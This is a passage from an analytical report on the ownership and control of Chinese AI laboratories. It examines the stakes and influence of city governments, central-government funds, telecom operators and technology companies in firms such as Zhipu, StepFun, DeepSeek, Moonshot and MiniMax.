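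| After the listing and the February shares | 445.8 million | 1.78% | 29.8% |
| After the July placing | 465.6 million | 1.71% | 28.6% |
| After the September placing | 487.6 million | 1.63% | 27.3% |
| After a Shanghai listing of the largest planned size | 526.4 million | 1.51% | 25.3% |

Zhipu hopes to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. At September's placing price, that would take about 24.5 million shares, so the result would fall between the last two rows. The 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds that Zhipu also sold in September could dilute shareholders further, because bondholders can exchange them for shares instead of taking repayment in 2027. If they exchanged at the placing price, they would receive about 33 million shares.

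If the 13.5% estimate for the five cities is right, they now hold about 11% together. The two stakes on record, Beijing's and Huafa's, total 3.3%.

Despite dilution, the Beijing fund's shares were worth HK$5.7 billion (about 4.9 billion yuan) at September's price, roughly 12 times what it paid. That gain is a reason to sell, particularly for an official who would be held responsible for losing it. The six-month lock-up from the listing ended on 8 July (The Business Times, *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong*, 2026), and holders bound only by that lock-up have since been free to sell. Under the 2026 rules, a city fund can't buy shares on the exchange to maintain its percentage.

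The new investors also changed who Zhipu depends on. The July 2026 placing alone raised HK$31.4 billion (roughly 27 billion yuan) in one morning, more than eight times what the five cities had put in. The few hundred million yuan from Chengdu announced in March 2025 was about 1% of that amount.

### The Shanghai listing

On 1 June 2026, Zhipu's board approved the plan to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's market for technology companies. Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan, of which 12 billion would go to large general-purpose models, 2 billion to the platform through which customers use them, and the rest to day-to-day needs, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026).

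Before a company can apply to list, an investment bank must prepare it and its managers for the obligations of a listing, a stage called tutoring (辅导). Regulators then inspect the result. Zhipu reached the inspection on 17 June, and its shareholders approved the share issue on 22 June. In early July some reports claimed it had withdrawn its tutoring filing. *撤回A股上市辅导备案？* (魏, 2026) reported that Zhipu denied this on 7 July and pointed out that the securities regulator's website showed the tutoring as complete. The issue still needed approval from the Shanghai exchange and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator.

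Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, so it can't meet an ordinary profit test. The STAar Market has a route for unprofitable companies, the "fifth standard", which is based on market value and research instead of earnings. By mid-2025 only 20 companies had used it, all of them drug developers. On the day Zhipu's pre-listing tutoring reached the inspection stage, the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced that the standard would also cover developers of large AI models, according to 21世纪经济报道's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). The change could also help Zhipu's rival MiniMax, which was exploring a STAR listing, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

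A Shanghai listing would suit the city funds too. Almost half of Zhipu's shares are unlisted and must be converted before they can be sold on the Hong Kong exchange. In July, holders outside the founders' group had 101.5 million of these unlisted shares. Once the company lists in Shanghai, they can eventually trade there, which would give a fund with a fixed end date somewhere to sell. The listing would also immediately reduce the cities' percentage stakes.

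### Who controls Zhipu

Zhipu's founders control the company for most purposes. In April 2025, well before the listing, the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes described Zhipu as having dispersed shares, no single controlling shareholder and centralised control.

The control comes from an agreement of 5 April 2023, which binds its parties to vote together for as long as they hold any shares. The parties are Zhipu's chairman Liu Debing, its chief executive Zhang Peng, the Tsinghua professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, their colleague Xu Bin, and three partnerships. Two of the partnerships have addresses in Hengqin, a part of Zhuhai, but this doesn't show a link to the city's Huafa Group. None of the city investors in the table above is a party to the agreement.

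The founders' group holds 27.3% of the votes. It usually doesn't need an absolute majority, because only votes cast are counted. If fewer than 55% of the shares vote, the group can pass an ordinary resolution alone. Under Chinese law, a merger or a change to the charter needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so the group can block either one if fewer than 82% of the shares vote. Merging Zhipu into a pooled international project would therefore require the founders' consent or a very high turnout against them.

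Zhipu's board has nine members. Liu, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi are parties to the voting agreement, Zhang Xiaohan is an executive, and three others are independent directors. The other two are Li Jiaqing, the president of Legend Capital, and Wang Meng, whose backer ET Net doesn't name. Even if a city nominated Wang, it would have one vote in nine.

Early investors in Chinese start-ups often negotiate a veto over large decisions, and some of the cities may have had one in 2025. Hong Kong's exchange requires such special rights to end when a company lists. After that, a shareholder with 1.6% has only the ordinary rights attached to its shares, which give it little say even over dilution. In June shareholders authorised the board to issue up to 89.2 million new shares, 20% of the existing total, and the board carried out the July placing without asking them again.

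Even if the cities acted as one shareholder, they would have only 11% on the generous estimate. Adding Legend, Meituan and Ant, assuming they have all kept their shares, brings the total to about 23.5%, still less than the founders' group. The cities would need the support of many ordinary investors to win a contested vote.

The local governments would also have trouble agreeing on how to vote. Hangzhou and Chengdu each gain if Zhipu hires there, and Beijing gains if the company stays. The shares belong to different levels of government, down to urban districts, whose officials compete with one another for investment and promotion. The national SASAC holds none of these shares.

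The best argument for adding the stakes together is that all these officials belong to one Party, so the central leadership could tell every city how to vote. But I find it hard to see why it would, since a leadership able to direct six city governments could more simply direct Zhipu.

### A national champion with scattered owners

There is plenty of evidence for calling Zhipu a national champion. The company began at Tsinghua, one of China's two most prestigious universities. Government investors in six cities backed it before it had much revenue, and the United States put it on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. Zhipu presents itself in similar terms. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* describes adapting its models to Chinese-made chips from the day of release and supplying "national-level large model infrastructure"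 abroad under the label of sovereign AI.

Zhipu's shareholder list can be read as evidence that local governments have little control over the company. No city is known to hold more than a few percent, the founders have more votes than all the cities combined, and since January the company's funding has come overwhelmingly from the stock market. On this reading, the number of cities that invested is also a sign of weak control, because a government that wanted to control Zhipu would have bought a large stake before the listing, when the whole company was valued at 24 billion yuan, instead of leaving rival governments to buy small ones.

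I think the second view is right about ownership. The first is right that officials favour the company, but most of its evidence has nothing to do with shares. Zhipu would still have its university origin, its place on an American blacklist and a listing rule that also helps MiniMax if the six cities had never invested. The city money did help in the spring of 2025, when Zhipu was losing money heavily and had no stock-market investors to turn to. The cities provided 1.8 billion yuan in a single month. This may have earned them goodwill from the founders, though that gives them less power than a vote would.

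### The state as a customer

A government can also influence a laboratory by buying from it. Zhipu sells access to its models over the internet, on computers it runs or rents, and also installs them on customers' own machines, which it calls on-premises deployment. Government offices, state banks and state-owned enterprises often prefer on-premises deployment because their data stays on their own machines.

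On-premises work brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, or 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue. This figure includes sales to private companies, so it doesn't show the state's share of revenue, but it does show that Zhipu relied heavily on large institutional customers. Total revenue was only 724 million yuan, so a single agency could have reduced it by 7% by cancelling a 50 million yuan contract, even without owning shares or holding a board seat.

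This dependence is falling. On-premises work made up 84.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, and its gross margin dropped from 66.0% to 48.8% in 2025 as the company put more resources into each delivery. Revenue from the online service almost quadrupled that year. Caijing puts the online platform's annualised revenue at about 1.7 billion yuan, more than twice the whole company's 2025 revenue. Zhipu raised its prices for the service by 83% and still lacked the computing power to meet demand, so it can do without a difficult customer.

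Sales to both kinds of customer cover little of Zhipu's spending. Its gross profit in 2025 was 297 million yuan, less than a tenth of the 3.18 billion it spent on research. The threat of losing a contract matters mostly because investors might see the loss as a sign that the company had fallen out of favour. Selling "sovereign AI" to foreign governments makes Zhipu dependent on the Chinese state in a different way, since such deals go more smoothly with the support of Chinese diplomats.

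### StepFun and its home city

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. The city's main state investment company, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, joined a funding round of several hundred million dollars at the end of 2024. In January 2026 StepFun announced another round of more than 5 billion yuan. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment took part through a fund it manages, alongside Pudong Venture Capital and the investment company of Xuhui, the district where StepFun has its offices. State investors from Wuxi and Xiamen also invested, as did Tencent and other private shareholders.

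Zhipu's government shareholders come from all over China, while StepFun's are mostly from Shanghai. Shanghai's municipal and district investors answer to the same city leadership, so they could coordinate much more easily than investors from Hangzhou and Chengdu could. Pudong Venture Capital has backed both Zhipu and StepFun, which suggests that it wants AI companies in Pudong and has little preference about which one succeeds.

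Shanghai may also own a larger share of StepFun than any city owns of Zhipu, but the published information is not enough to confirm this. New investors putting in 5 billion yuan would receive 20% of StepFun if it were worth 25 billion yuan after the deal, but 10% if it were worth 50 billion, and only some of those investors belong to the Shanghai government. The division of votes between Jiang, the other managers and the investors is not public either.

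StepFun's investors may still have rights that Zhipu's investors lost in January. A shareholder with 5% of a private company can have a board seat, a veto over a sale or a new funding round, and the right to have its shares bought back, if the founders agreed to these terms when they needed the money. StepFun has more reason to agree to such terms than Zhipu does now, because it has fewer alternatives to Chinese state money. It has no stock-market investors, and the government has told it not to take American capital without clearance.

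StepFun has reportedly considered its own listing in Hong Kong. To list there, it would have to disclose its large shareholders and any voting agreement among its founders, and Shanghai's investors would have to give up most of their special rights.

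## The national AI fund and other central-government investors

The central government also buys shares in AI companies. Its best-known fund for this is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), which has 60.06 billion yuan. The industry ministry (MIIT) and the finance ministry set it up, according to BCCCI's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, citing a briefing by MIIT's chief engineer. The fund won approval on 17 January 2025 and has a 13-year term, so it can hold shares until about 2038. Its declared targets are computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and officials want it to invest early and in small companies (zhangxinyue, 2025, on TMTPost's English site).

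### Where the 60 billion yuan came from

The national AI fund's money came from a semiconductor fund. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its chip fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan. The finance ministry has the largest stake, alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments, according to Fortune (2024). The chip fund then put 60 billion yuan, about 17% of its capital, into the national AI fund. It is the AI fund's only limited partner, so the AI fund added almost no new money.

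The other 60 million yuan, 0.1% of the total, came from the management side. The fund's manager is Guozhi Investment, a firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The fund's office is in Xuhui, the Shanghai district that invested in StepFun.

Formally, a Shanghai firm manages the national fund's shares, and the finance ministry is two steps away, as a shareholder in the limited partner. The two ministries can still expect Guozhi to listen to them, because they founded the fund and wrote its mandate. That influence comes from their authority over state bodies and does not depend on a place in the ownership chain.

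### What the fund has bought

On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, told reporters the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects but didn't name any. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) counted three disclosed direct investments, all in leading model developers. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), from the investment blog 战投观察, found about 16 by searching the company register and news reports. The known amounts add up to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months.

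| Company | Business | Date | Size of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | June 2026 | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Language models | By October 2026 | Amount not public |
| Kling | Video-generating models | August 2026 | 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | By October 2026 | 0.80% |
| Chaitin (长亭科技) | AI security | By October 2026 | 8.95% |
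| Deep Robotics (云深处科技) | Robots | By October 2026 | 3.81% |
| 艾捷科芯 | Chip design | July 2026 | Probably no more than 2.4% |
| 识渊科技 | A technology company in Shenzhen | November 2026 | Part of a 15% block of new shares |

The last two sizes are estimates from the register. National Business Daily (2026) reported that the chip designer's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan when the fund invested in it. The new shares made up 2.4% of the company, so the fund owns at most that much unless it also bought existing shares. The same calculation for the Shenzhen company, using figures that Sina published, gives 15.4%, but the fund split those new shares with at least one venture firm.

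DeepSeek and Kling together received 2.38 billion yuan, or 44% of the known total. The fund also invested in Moonshot and iFlytek, so model developers have probably received more than half of the money. Most of the fund's deals, however, appear to be in robots, chips, security and other applications.

The fund's role in Moonshot's funding round is unclear. 战投观察 reports that the fund led the round, while Caixin reports only that it took part. The difference matters because a lead investor usually negotiates the price and often gets a board seat. The stake is small either way. The round raised over $3.5 billion and valued Moonshot at $35 billion, so its investors together got roughly 10% of the company. If the fund invested as much as it did in Kling, it owns about 0.6%.

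More is public about Kling, because its parent, the video app Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong and had to publish the terms. The fund and a much smaller investor in the deal, the robotics arm of the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand, both got redemption rights, a form of buy-back clause, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). It would be odd for an investor to ask for such rights if it wanted a permanent hold on a strategic company.

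These purchases also fit poorly with the instruction to invest early and in small companies. The fund bought into Kling at a valuation of about 123 billion yuan, and DeepSeek was valued at about 350 billion yuan after its first round. The fund has followed the instruction better in robotics and security, where it also has larger stakes.

### How far 60 billion yuan goes

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026 and 105.5 billion in a second round that autumn, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. The total of 156.5 billion yuan is 2.6 times what the national AI fund has to spend until 2038. The fund supplied about 2% of the first round. DeepSeek's founder put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, about 20 times as much as the fund.

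If the fund had spent all of its remaining money, about 54.7 billion yuan, on new DeepSeek shares at the June price, it would have owned less than 14% of the company.

The fund can invest about 4.6 billion yuan a year if its capital is spread evenly over 13 years. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* puts expected AI investment in China in 2026 at US$139 billion, or about 950 billion yuan, so the fund's annual average is about 0.5% of the total. Most of that total goes on data centres and chips, however, and the fund is much larger relative to the needs of a young robot company.

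### The internet fund and the SASAC fund

The China Internet Investment Fund is older and has made many more investments. The finance ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots, set it up in 2017. According to 战投观察, it has received 30.1 billion of a planned 100 billion yuan and backed 100 companies, at least 36 of which work on AI. Six of those develop models, including the speech company Unisound and ModelBest, which makes small models that run on phones and in cars.

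The internet fund began investing before the national AI fund did. It led a 600-million-yuan round for Unisound in 2018, seven years before the company listed in Hong Kong, and bought into the robot maker Unitree in 2022. Thirty-six of its companies have gone public, while none of the national AI fund's companies has done so yet. But none of the six model developers is among China's leading laboratories, so the internet fund has little influence over the most advanced models despite its long record.

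SASAC, the central government's shareholder in its own companies, launched a third fund in October 2025, with 51 billion yuan for strategic emerging industries, of which AI is only one. SASAC mainly cares about the future of the companies it already owns. Many of them are in old industries such as steel, oil and power, and the fund gives them a way into newer ones. An AI developer that takes this money may therefore find customers among the state-owned enterprises, which could be worth more than the investment. Even if SASAC spent its whole fund on AI, that fund and the national AI fund would together have only 111 billion yuan, about 70% of what DeepSeek raised in 2026.

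### Telecom operators as shareholders

The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, took stakes in several model developers in 2026, including DeepSeek. Unlike the government funds, they have a commercial reason to invest, because they own data centres and want customers for them.

All three operators sell AI subscriptions, starting at 9.9 yuan a month, according to *MWC Shanghai 2026 Reveals China's AI Infrastructure Lead* (廖, 2026). The plans are priced in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) reported that China Mobile plans to invest 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027 and to have seven data centres of about a gigawatt each. That one-year investment would be well above the national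 AI fund's entire capital.

Those data centres earn money only if people run models on them. An operator with a stake in a developer learns early what the next model will need, and perhaps gets priority in hosting it.

China Mobile has done this the longest, through a 26-billion-yuan fund it created in 2022 to strengthen its supply chain. About 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, quantum technology and robots. In April 2025 China Mobile grouped 21 of these companies into an "AI fleet", with six working on computing, four on models (including iFlytek) and eleven on applications. China Mobile often works with companies after buying shares in them. For example, the quantum company 弧光量子 already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and the two began joint research after the investment in September 2026.

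A telecom operator can get much of this without owning shares in a developer. In October 2026 China Telecom's AI subsidiary agreed to combine its cloud and sales network with ModelBest's small models and to do joint research. ChinaTechNews' *China Telecom Just Made a Massive AI Bet* (2026) mentions no purchase of shares.

Profit is also a motive. Two companies backed by China Mobile's fund, Unitree and the chip designer Moore Threads, have gone public, and Unitree's shares were up more than 629% at one point on their first day of trading. Policy duty is harder to separate from the other motives. The central government has the final say over who runs the operators, and a manager who helps a national champion pleases the government and also brings in business for the operator's data centres.

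If a telecom operator gains power over an AI developer, it will probably do so by supplying computing capacity. A developer that trains or serves its models in China Mobile's data centres would be in trouble if it lost access, and a shareholder with 1% of the votes can't make a comparable threat. The operator has less power if the developer can move to Alibaba's or Tencent's cloud.

### How central shareholders differ from cities

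Unlike a city, the central government collects taxes from laboratories anywhere in China, so a central fund has little reason to object if researchers move from Hangzhou to Beijing, or from either city into an international project. The national AI fund can also hold its investments longer than most city funds can.

Central investors also have different aims, though. The robot maker Galbot has taken money from the internet fund, China Mobile's fund and the national AI fund. An internet regulator, a telecom company and the industry ministry (MIIT) are behind these funds, respectively, and the finance ministry co-founded two of them. China Mobile wants customers for its cloud. MIIT wants Chinese industry to use more AI, and the chip fund that supplied the national AI fund's money would benefit if that AI ran on Chinese chips. The State Council would have to step in to settle disputes among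 these investors, but this would be easier than settling disputes among six cities because the investors are all part of the central government.

### Whether the fund directs Chinese AI

There is little sign that China's leading AI laboratories have changed what they build because of the national AI fund, as they would if it directed the industry. Official accounts present the fund as "national-level patient capital" that will secure China's future lead in AI.

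The fund invested late in the most important developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already built internationally known models when it bought shares in them, and Kuaishou had developed Kling in-house. The fund's largest known stake in any of the four model developers is 1.14%, in Kling. A stake that small would give even a hostile shareholder little voting influence.

State investors would most plausibly steer developers on their choice of chips, given where the money came from. TMTPost cites reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it had previously used only to run finished models. This would serve the chip fund's goals, but DeepSeek also had commercial reasons, since the rent for Nvidia's best chips rose sharply in 2026. Zhipu also adapts its models to Chinese chips, though the national AI fund isn't a known shareholder.

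The fund may help companies by signalling their promise to other investors, as Beraja and colleagues suggest government investors do, but this is a weak defence of the claim in DeepSeek's case. The effect they found was strongest for companies that had produced little software, and Tencent did not need the fund's 980-million-yuan investment to notice DeepSeek. Having the fund as a shareholder could make a real difference to a chip designer or robot start-up that few investors have heard of, and with possibly more than 50 billion yuan left to spend, the fund can invest in many of them.

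The signal may be more useful to DeepSeek in its dealings with officials. With the national AI fund as a shareholder, even at 0.28%, the company can point to central approval when it asks a province for land or electricity.

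## Technology companies as owners of laboratories and investors in start-ups

Alibaba is one of the largest shareholders in Moonshot, whose Kimi models compete with Alibaba's own Qwen models. Several of China's big technology companies both run their own laboratories and invest in competing start-ups. A company can give orders to its own laboratory but has to persuade a start-up in which it holds a minority stake.

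The main in-house laboratories are Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed (which makes the models behind Doubao), Tencent's Hunyuan and Baidu's Ernie. They are part of their parent companies and have no shares of their own to sell. A city fund that wanted a stake in Qwen would have to buy shares in Alibaba itself, and the 2026 rules bar government funds from buying them on the stock exchange.

### How the parents pay for their laboratories

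The parent companies pay for their AI work mostly out of older businesses, such as online shopping at Alibaba and games and advertising at Tencent. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives capital spending of 126.1 billion yuan for the year to March 2026, up from 32.1 billion and 86.0 billion in the two previous years. Some of this went to warehouses and offices rather than AI, but the year's total was still about twice what the national AI fund has for 13 years.

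Alibaba's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. They brought in 76.2 billion yuan that year, 53% less than the year before, because the company was spending heavily on 30-minute delivery as well as on its cloud. Capital spending exceeded that amount by about 50 billion yuan. Alibaba ran down its financial investments, sold stakes in other companies and issued bonds that investors can exchange for shares. It still had 521 billion yuan in cash and investments it could sell, enough to cover a gap of that size for about ten years.

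Spending has risen since then. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 120 billion yuan on AI in a single quarter of 2026, almost as much as Alibaba's capital spending in the whole previous fiscal year. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders know its budget only from press reports.

An in-house laboratory depends on how its parent's other businesses are doing. If Alibaba had fared worse in the delivery war, it might have delayed Qwen's next data centre.

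### Why Qwen is hard to separate from Alibaba

In March 2026 Alibaba combined several AI teams in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, led directly by its chief executive, Wu Yongming (Caixin Global, 2026). An official who wants something from the Qwen laboratory therefore needs to convince only one executive. Separating Qwen from Alibaba would be much harder, because it shares chips, data centres and users with the rest of the company.

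Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and outside customers were using more than 60% of them. Alibaba plans to design T-Head's chips together with its cloud systems and models, which should make the models cheaper to run on Alibaba's machines. A Qwen team that moved elsewhere would have to adapt its software to other chips or remain a T-Head customer.

Alibaba's users are harder to replace than the chips. The company expects many future advances to come from data on how customers use its models in real tasks. Its Qwen app is fully integrated with its shopping site, Taobao, so people can shop by talking to the app, which also connects to the group's maps, travel and payment services. Records of what people buy and where they go are sensitive, and Chinese data law would make it difficult to give them to a project with foreign members.

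Without Alibaba, Qwen would consist of researchers, code and trained models. Anyone can already download many of the models. A pooled international project that took in Qwen would therefore gain mainly the researchers, and would have to rent computers from Alibaba or supply its own.

A parent company can at least partly detach a laboratory, as Kuaishou did with Kling, its video-model business. Kling raised $3 billion from outside investors in 2026, in exchange for about a sixth of the company at its valuation. Tencent took part and, days later, reduced its long-held stake in Kuaishou, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026). But investors can value Kling because it sells its own product. Much of Qwen's value to Alibaba lies in cloud contracts and shopping, and it would be hard to say how much of that revenue to attribute to the laboratory.

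### Who owns the parents

None of the main owners of the four parents is a Chinese government body.

| Parent | Main owners | Who has the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Many investors, through the New York and Hong Kong exchanges | Shareholders vote, but a group of senior managers nominates much of the board |
| Tencent | Prosus, a Dutch-listed investment company, with about 23% in 2025; founder Ma Huateng with under 10% | One vote per share |
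| Baidu | Many investors; founder Robin Li with under a fifth | Li has more than half, through shares with ten votes each |
| ByteDance | Global investment firms about 60%, the founder and the employees about 20% each, by the company's 2023 account | Founder Zhang Yiming reportedly has a majority |

Alibaba is unusual in that a group of its managers, the Alibaba Partnership, may nominate up to a simple majority of the directors, however few shares its members own. Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* explains that Hong Kong's listing rules class this right as weighted voting, the same category as a founder's shares carrying ten votes each. In March 2026 the board had ten members, six of them independent directors.

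Most of Alibaba's assets belong to subsidiaries that its Cayman parent owns through ordinary shareholdings. The licensed companies that Alibaba controls only by contract hold less than a tenth of the group's assets.

Foreign ownership would make it expensive to transfer a technology company's models to an international project. If the Chinese government moved Qwen into such a project without paying for it, investors in New York and London would bear part of the loss, and some of them would probably be citizens of the project's other member states. The state holds small special stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of some technology groups, but these are a form of regulation and bring in almost no money.

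### Moonshot's investors

Yang Zhilin, who had done research at Google and Meta and taught at Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in 2023. By March 2024 Alibaba had invested about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI*. Alibaba received preferred shares, whose holders usually have the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold, and can often veto large decisions.

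Moonshot has sold many new shares since then, so the 36% figure is badly out of date. The table uses the funding history in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a page for investors, and adds a February 2026 round from CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). The last column shows the stake Alibaba would hold if it had neither bought nor sold shares after February 2024, assuming each valuation includes the new money.

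| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Alibaba's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 36% |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion | 33% |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | 29% |
| February 2026 | Not public | Over $10 billion | Below 29% |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | Below 26% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Below 23.5% |
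| October 2026 | Not public | About $50 billion | Lower again |

Alibaba took part in the December 2025 round, so its stake may be a little higher than this. A reasonable guess is 20% to 25%. At July's valuation, 23% of Moonshot was worth about $8 billion, ten times what Alibaba had paid by March 2024.

Deng notes that Tencent was one of Moonshot's earliest backers. Tencent also joined the December round, but the size of its stake is not public.

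State-linked investors first put money into Moonshot AI in 2026. China Mobile invested in May alongside Meituan and the private-equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network. The national AI fund was among the lead investors in a July round, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*. The May investors together received about 10% of the company, which the July round reduced to 9%. If China Mobile supplied a third of the May money, it holds about 3%, and the state's total stake, including an estimated 0.6% for the national AI fund, is less than 4%.

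Moonshot did not need state money to complete the July round. It sought $1 billion to $2 billion and was offered far more, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Because other investors were also waiting to invest, the national AI fund was in a weak position to ask for special rights.

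### Paying with cloud credit

Press reports in 2024 said that Alibaba provided nearly half of its $800 million investment in Moonshot as credit for its cloud services, so it received some of its shares in exchange for a promise of computing time. Moonshot could use the credit to train models on Alibaba's machines, but not to pay salaries or buy services from Tencent's cloud.

Paying partly in computing credit makes the investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose Alibaba paid $400 million in cash and $400 million in credit, and that providing the computing cost it only $250 million because some of its machines would otherwise have been idle. Its 36% stake in Moonshot would then have cost it $650 million, which values the company at $1.8 billion instead of the $2.2 billion implied by the headline price of $800 million. A shareholder list doesn't show this difference, because shares bought with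 credit carry the same rights as shares bought with cash.

The start-up can still gain from such a deal. In early 2024 good chips were scarce in China, and a young company might not have found enough to rent even if it had cash. But the deal also made the start-up dependent on a competitor's data centres.

Cloud credit ties a start-up to its investor only until the credit runs out. Moonshot raised $5.5 billion in May and July 2026 alone, nearly 14 times the value of the supposed credit, and can now choose where to buy computing. The credit therefore gave Alibaba the most power over Moonshot when the start-up was small.

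### The planned listing

At the end of 2025 Yang told staff that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and no urgent need to go public. But in July 2026 the company sent its investors a resolution asking them to approve a listing in Hong Kong, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot's backers therefore have a say in at least one large decision.

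Moonshot reportedly filed for a Hong Kong IPO at the start of September, aiming to raise about $3 billion, but declined to comment (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026). Because the filing was confidential, the prospectus and its full list of shareholders stay private until late in the process. A week later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was also considering Shanghai.

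Moonshot had not listed by early December, and Sacra gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target. The listing was delayed partly because new Chinese rules pushed Moonshot to replace its Cayman parent with a Chinese company, a change it was still completing in mid-November.

Moonshot is also in a legal dispute with Recurrent.ai, a software firm that Yang and Moonshot's technology chief, Zhang Yutao, co-founded in 2016. Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares, but the firm and some of its investors claim that the two men set up Moonshot without the approval of Recurrent's board. They want compensation equal to another 10.5% of the original shares, according to ChinaTechNews' *Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). Yang denies wrongdoing, and the two sides were discussing a settlement in October while an arbitration continued in Hong Kong.

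The dispute gives a rare clue to how much of Moonshot its founders own. One anonymous person valued 10.5% of the original shares at more than $700 million when the whole company was worth $30 billion. That is about 2.3% of the company, which implies that all the original shares had been diluted to about 22% of Moonshot, or about 20% without Recurrent's. Unless the founders received more shares later, Alibaba may own more of Moonshot than they do. These figures rest on a single estimate and don't measure voting power, since the founders may have extra votes.

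Recurrent's lawyers also allege, without giving evidence, that in April 2023 someone moved servers holding language-model data from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission. If an arbitrator agreed, part of Moonshot's early data might belong to someone else. The members of a pooled project would want the claim settled before they accepted the laboratory.

### MiniMax

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It had planned to raise HK$4.19 billion, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Its prospectus showed Alibaba as the largest outside shareholder, with nearly 14%. The investment firm Hillhouse and the game maker miHoYo each held 6 to 7%, and Tencent held less than 3%. Alibaba also committed in advance to buy shares in the listing, according to Rallies' *Alibaba Anchors $350M MiniMax IPO as Cloud Intelligence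 Revenues Jump 34%*.

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax gives it little control because the founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. When MiniMax listed, Hong Kong allowed up to ten votes per share and required the holders of such shares to own at least 10% of the company. A founder with 10% of the company and ten votes per share would have 53% of the votes. Every share has one vote on a few matters, such as changes to the company's charter. Zhipu's founders have no such shares and rely on their agreement to vote together.

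Chinese state money in MiniMax appears to be limited. Press reports in July 2025 named a Shanghai state investor in a round of nearly $300 million that valued the company at more than $4 billion. Together, the investors in that round would have received less than 7.5% of the company, and the listing then diluted their stake. If those reports are complete, the state owns less of MiniMax than Alibaba does, probably much less.

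### What a start-up gets from a corporate investor

City funds can offer start-ups money, office space and help with permits, while Alibaba and Tencent can offer computing capacity, which model developers often need more than office space. In 2026, for example, demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity. A shareholder with its own cloud can give a start-up priority access to chips.

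Corporate investors also bring customers. Alibaba can sell a start-up's models to its existing cloud customers, and Meituan could use them in its delivery business. Unlike city funds, these investors rarely require start-ups to open local offices or list their shares by a set date.

Technology companies that invest in start-ups sometimes get a board seat, which lets them learn about new models before the public does. This is useful to those with their own laboratories. Alibaba gains if Moonshot's Kimi succeeds, because its stake in Moonshot rises in value, and it also gains if its own model, Qwen, takes Kimi's customers. Sacra points out that a company renting Alibaba's cloud can buy Qwen in the same contract without dealing with Moonshot.

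A start-up's founders therefore have good reason to take money from several rivals. Moonshot's shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile, and at least three of them could supply it with computing. If Alibaba tried to limit its capacity, Moonshot could turn to the others. A start-up with only one corporate backer would be much more exposed to such limits.

Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, and by September the company was discussing terms on which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi. Moonshot needs less help from Alibaba with sales as its overseas business grows, but it still needs computing capacity to train its next model.

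### From Beijing to Moonshot by way of Alibaba

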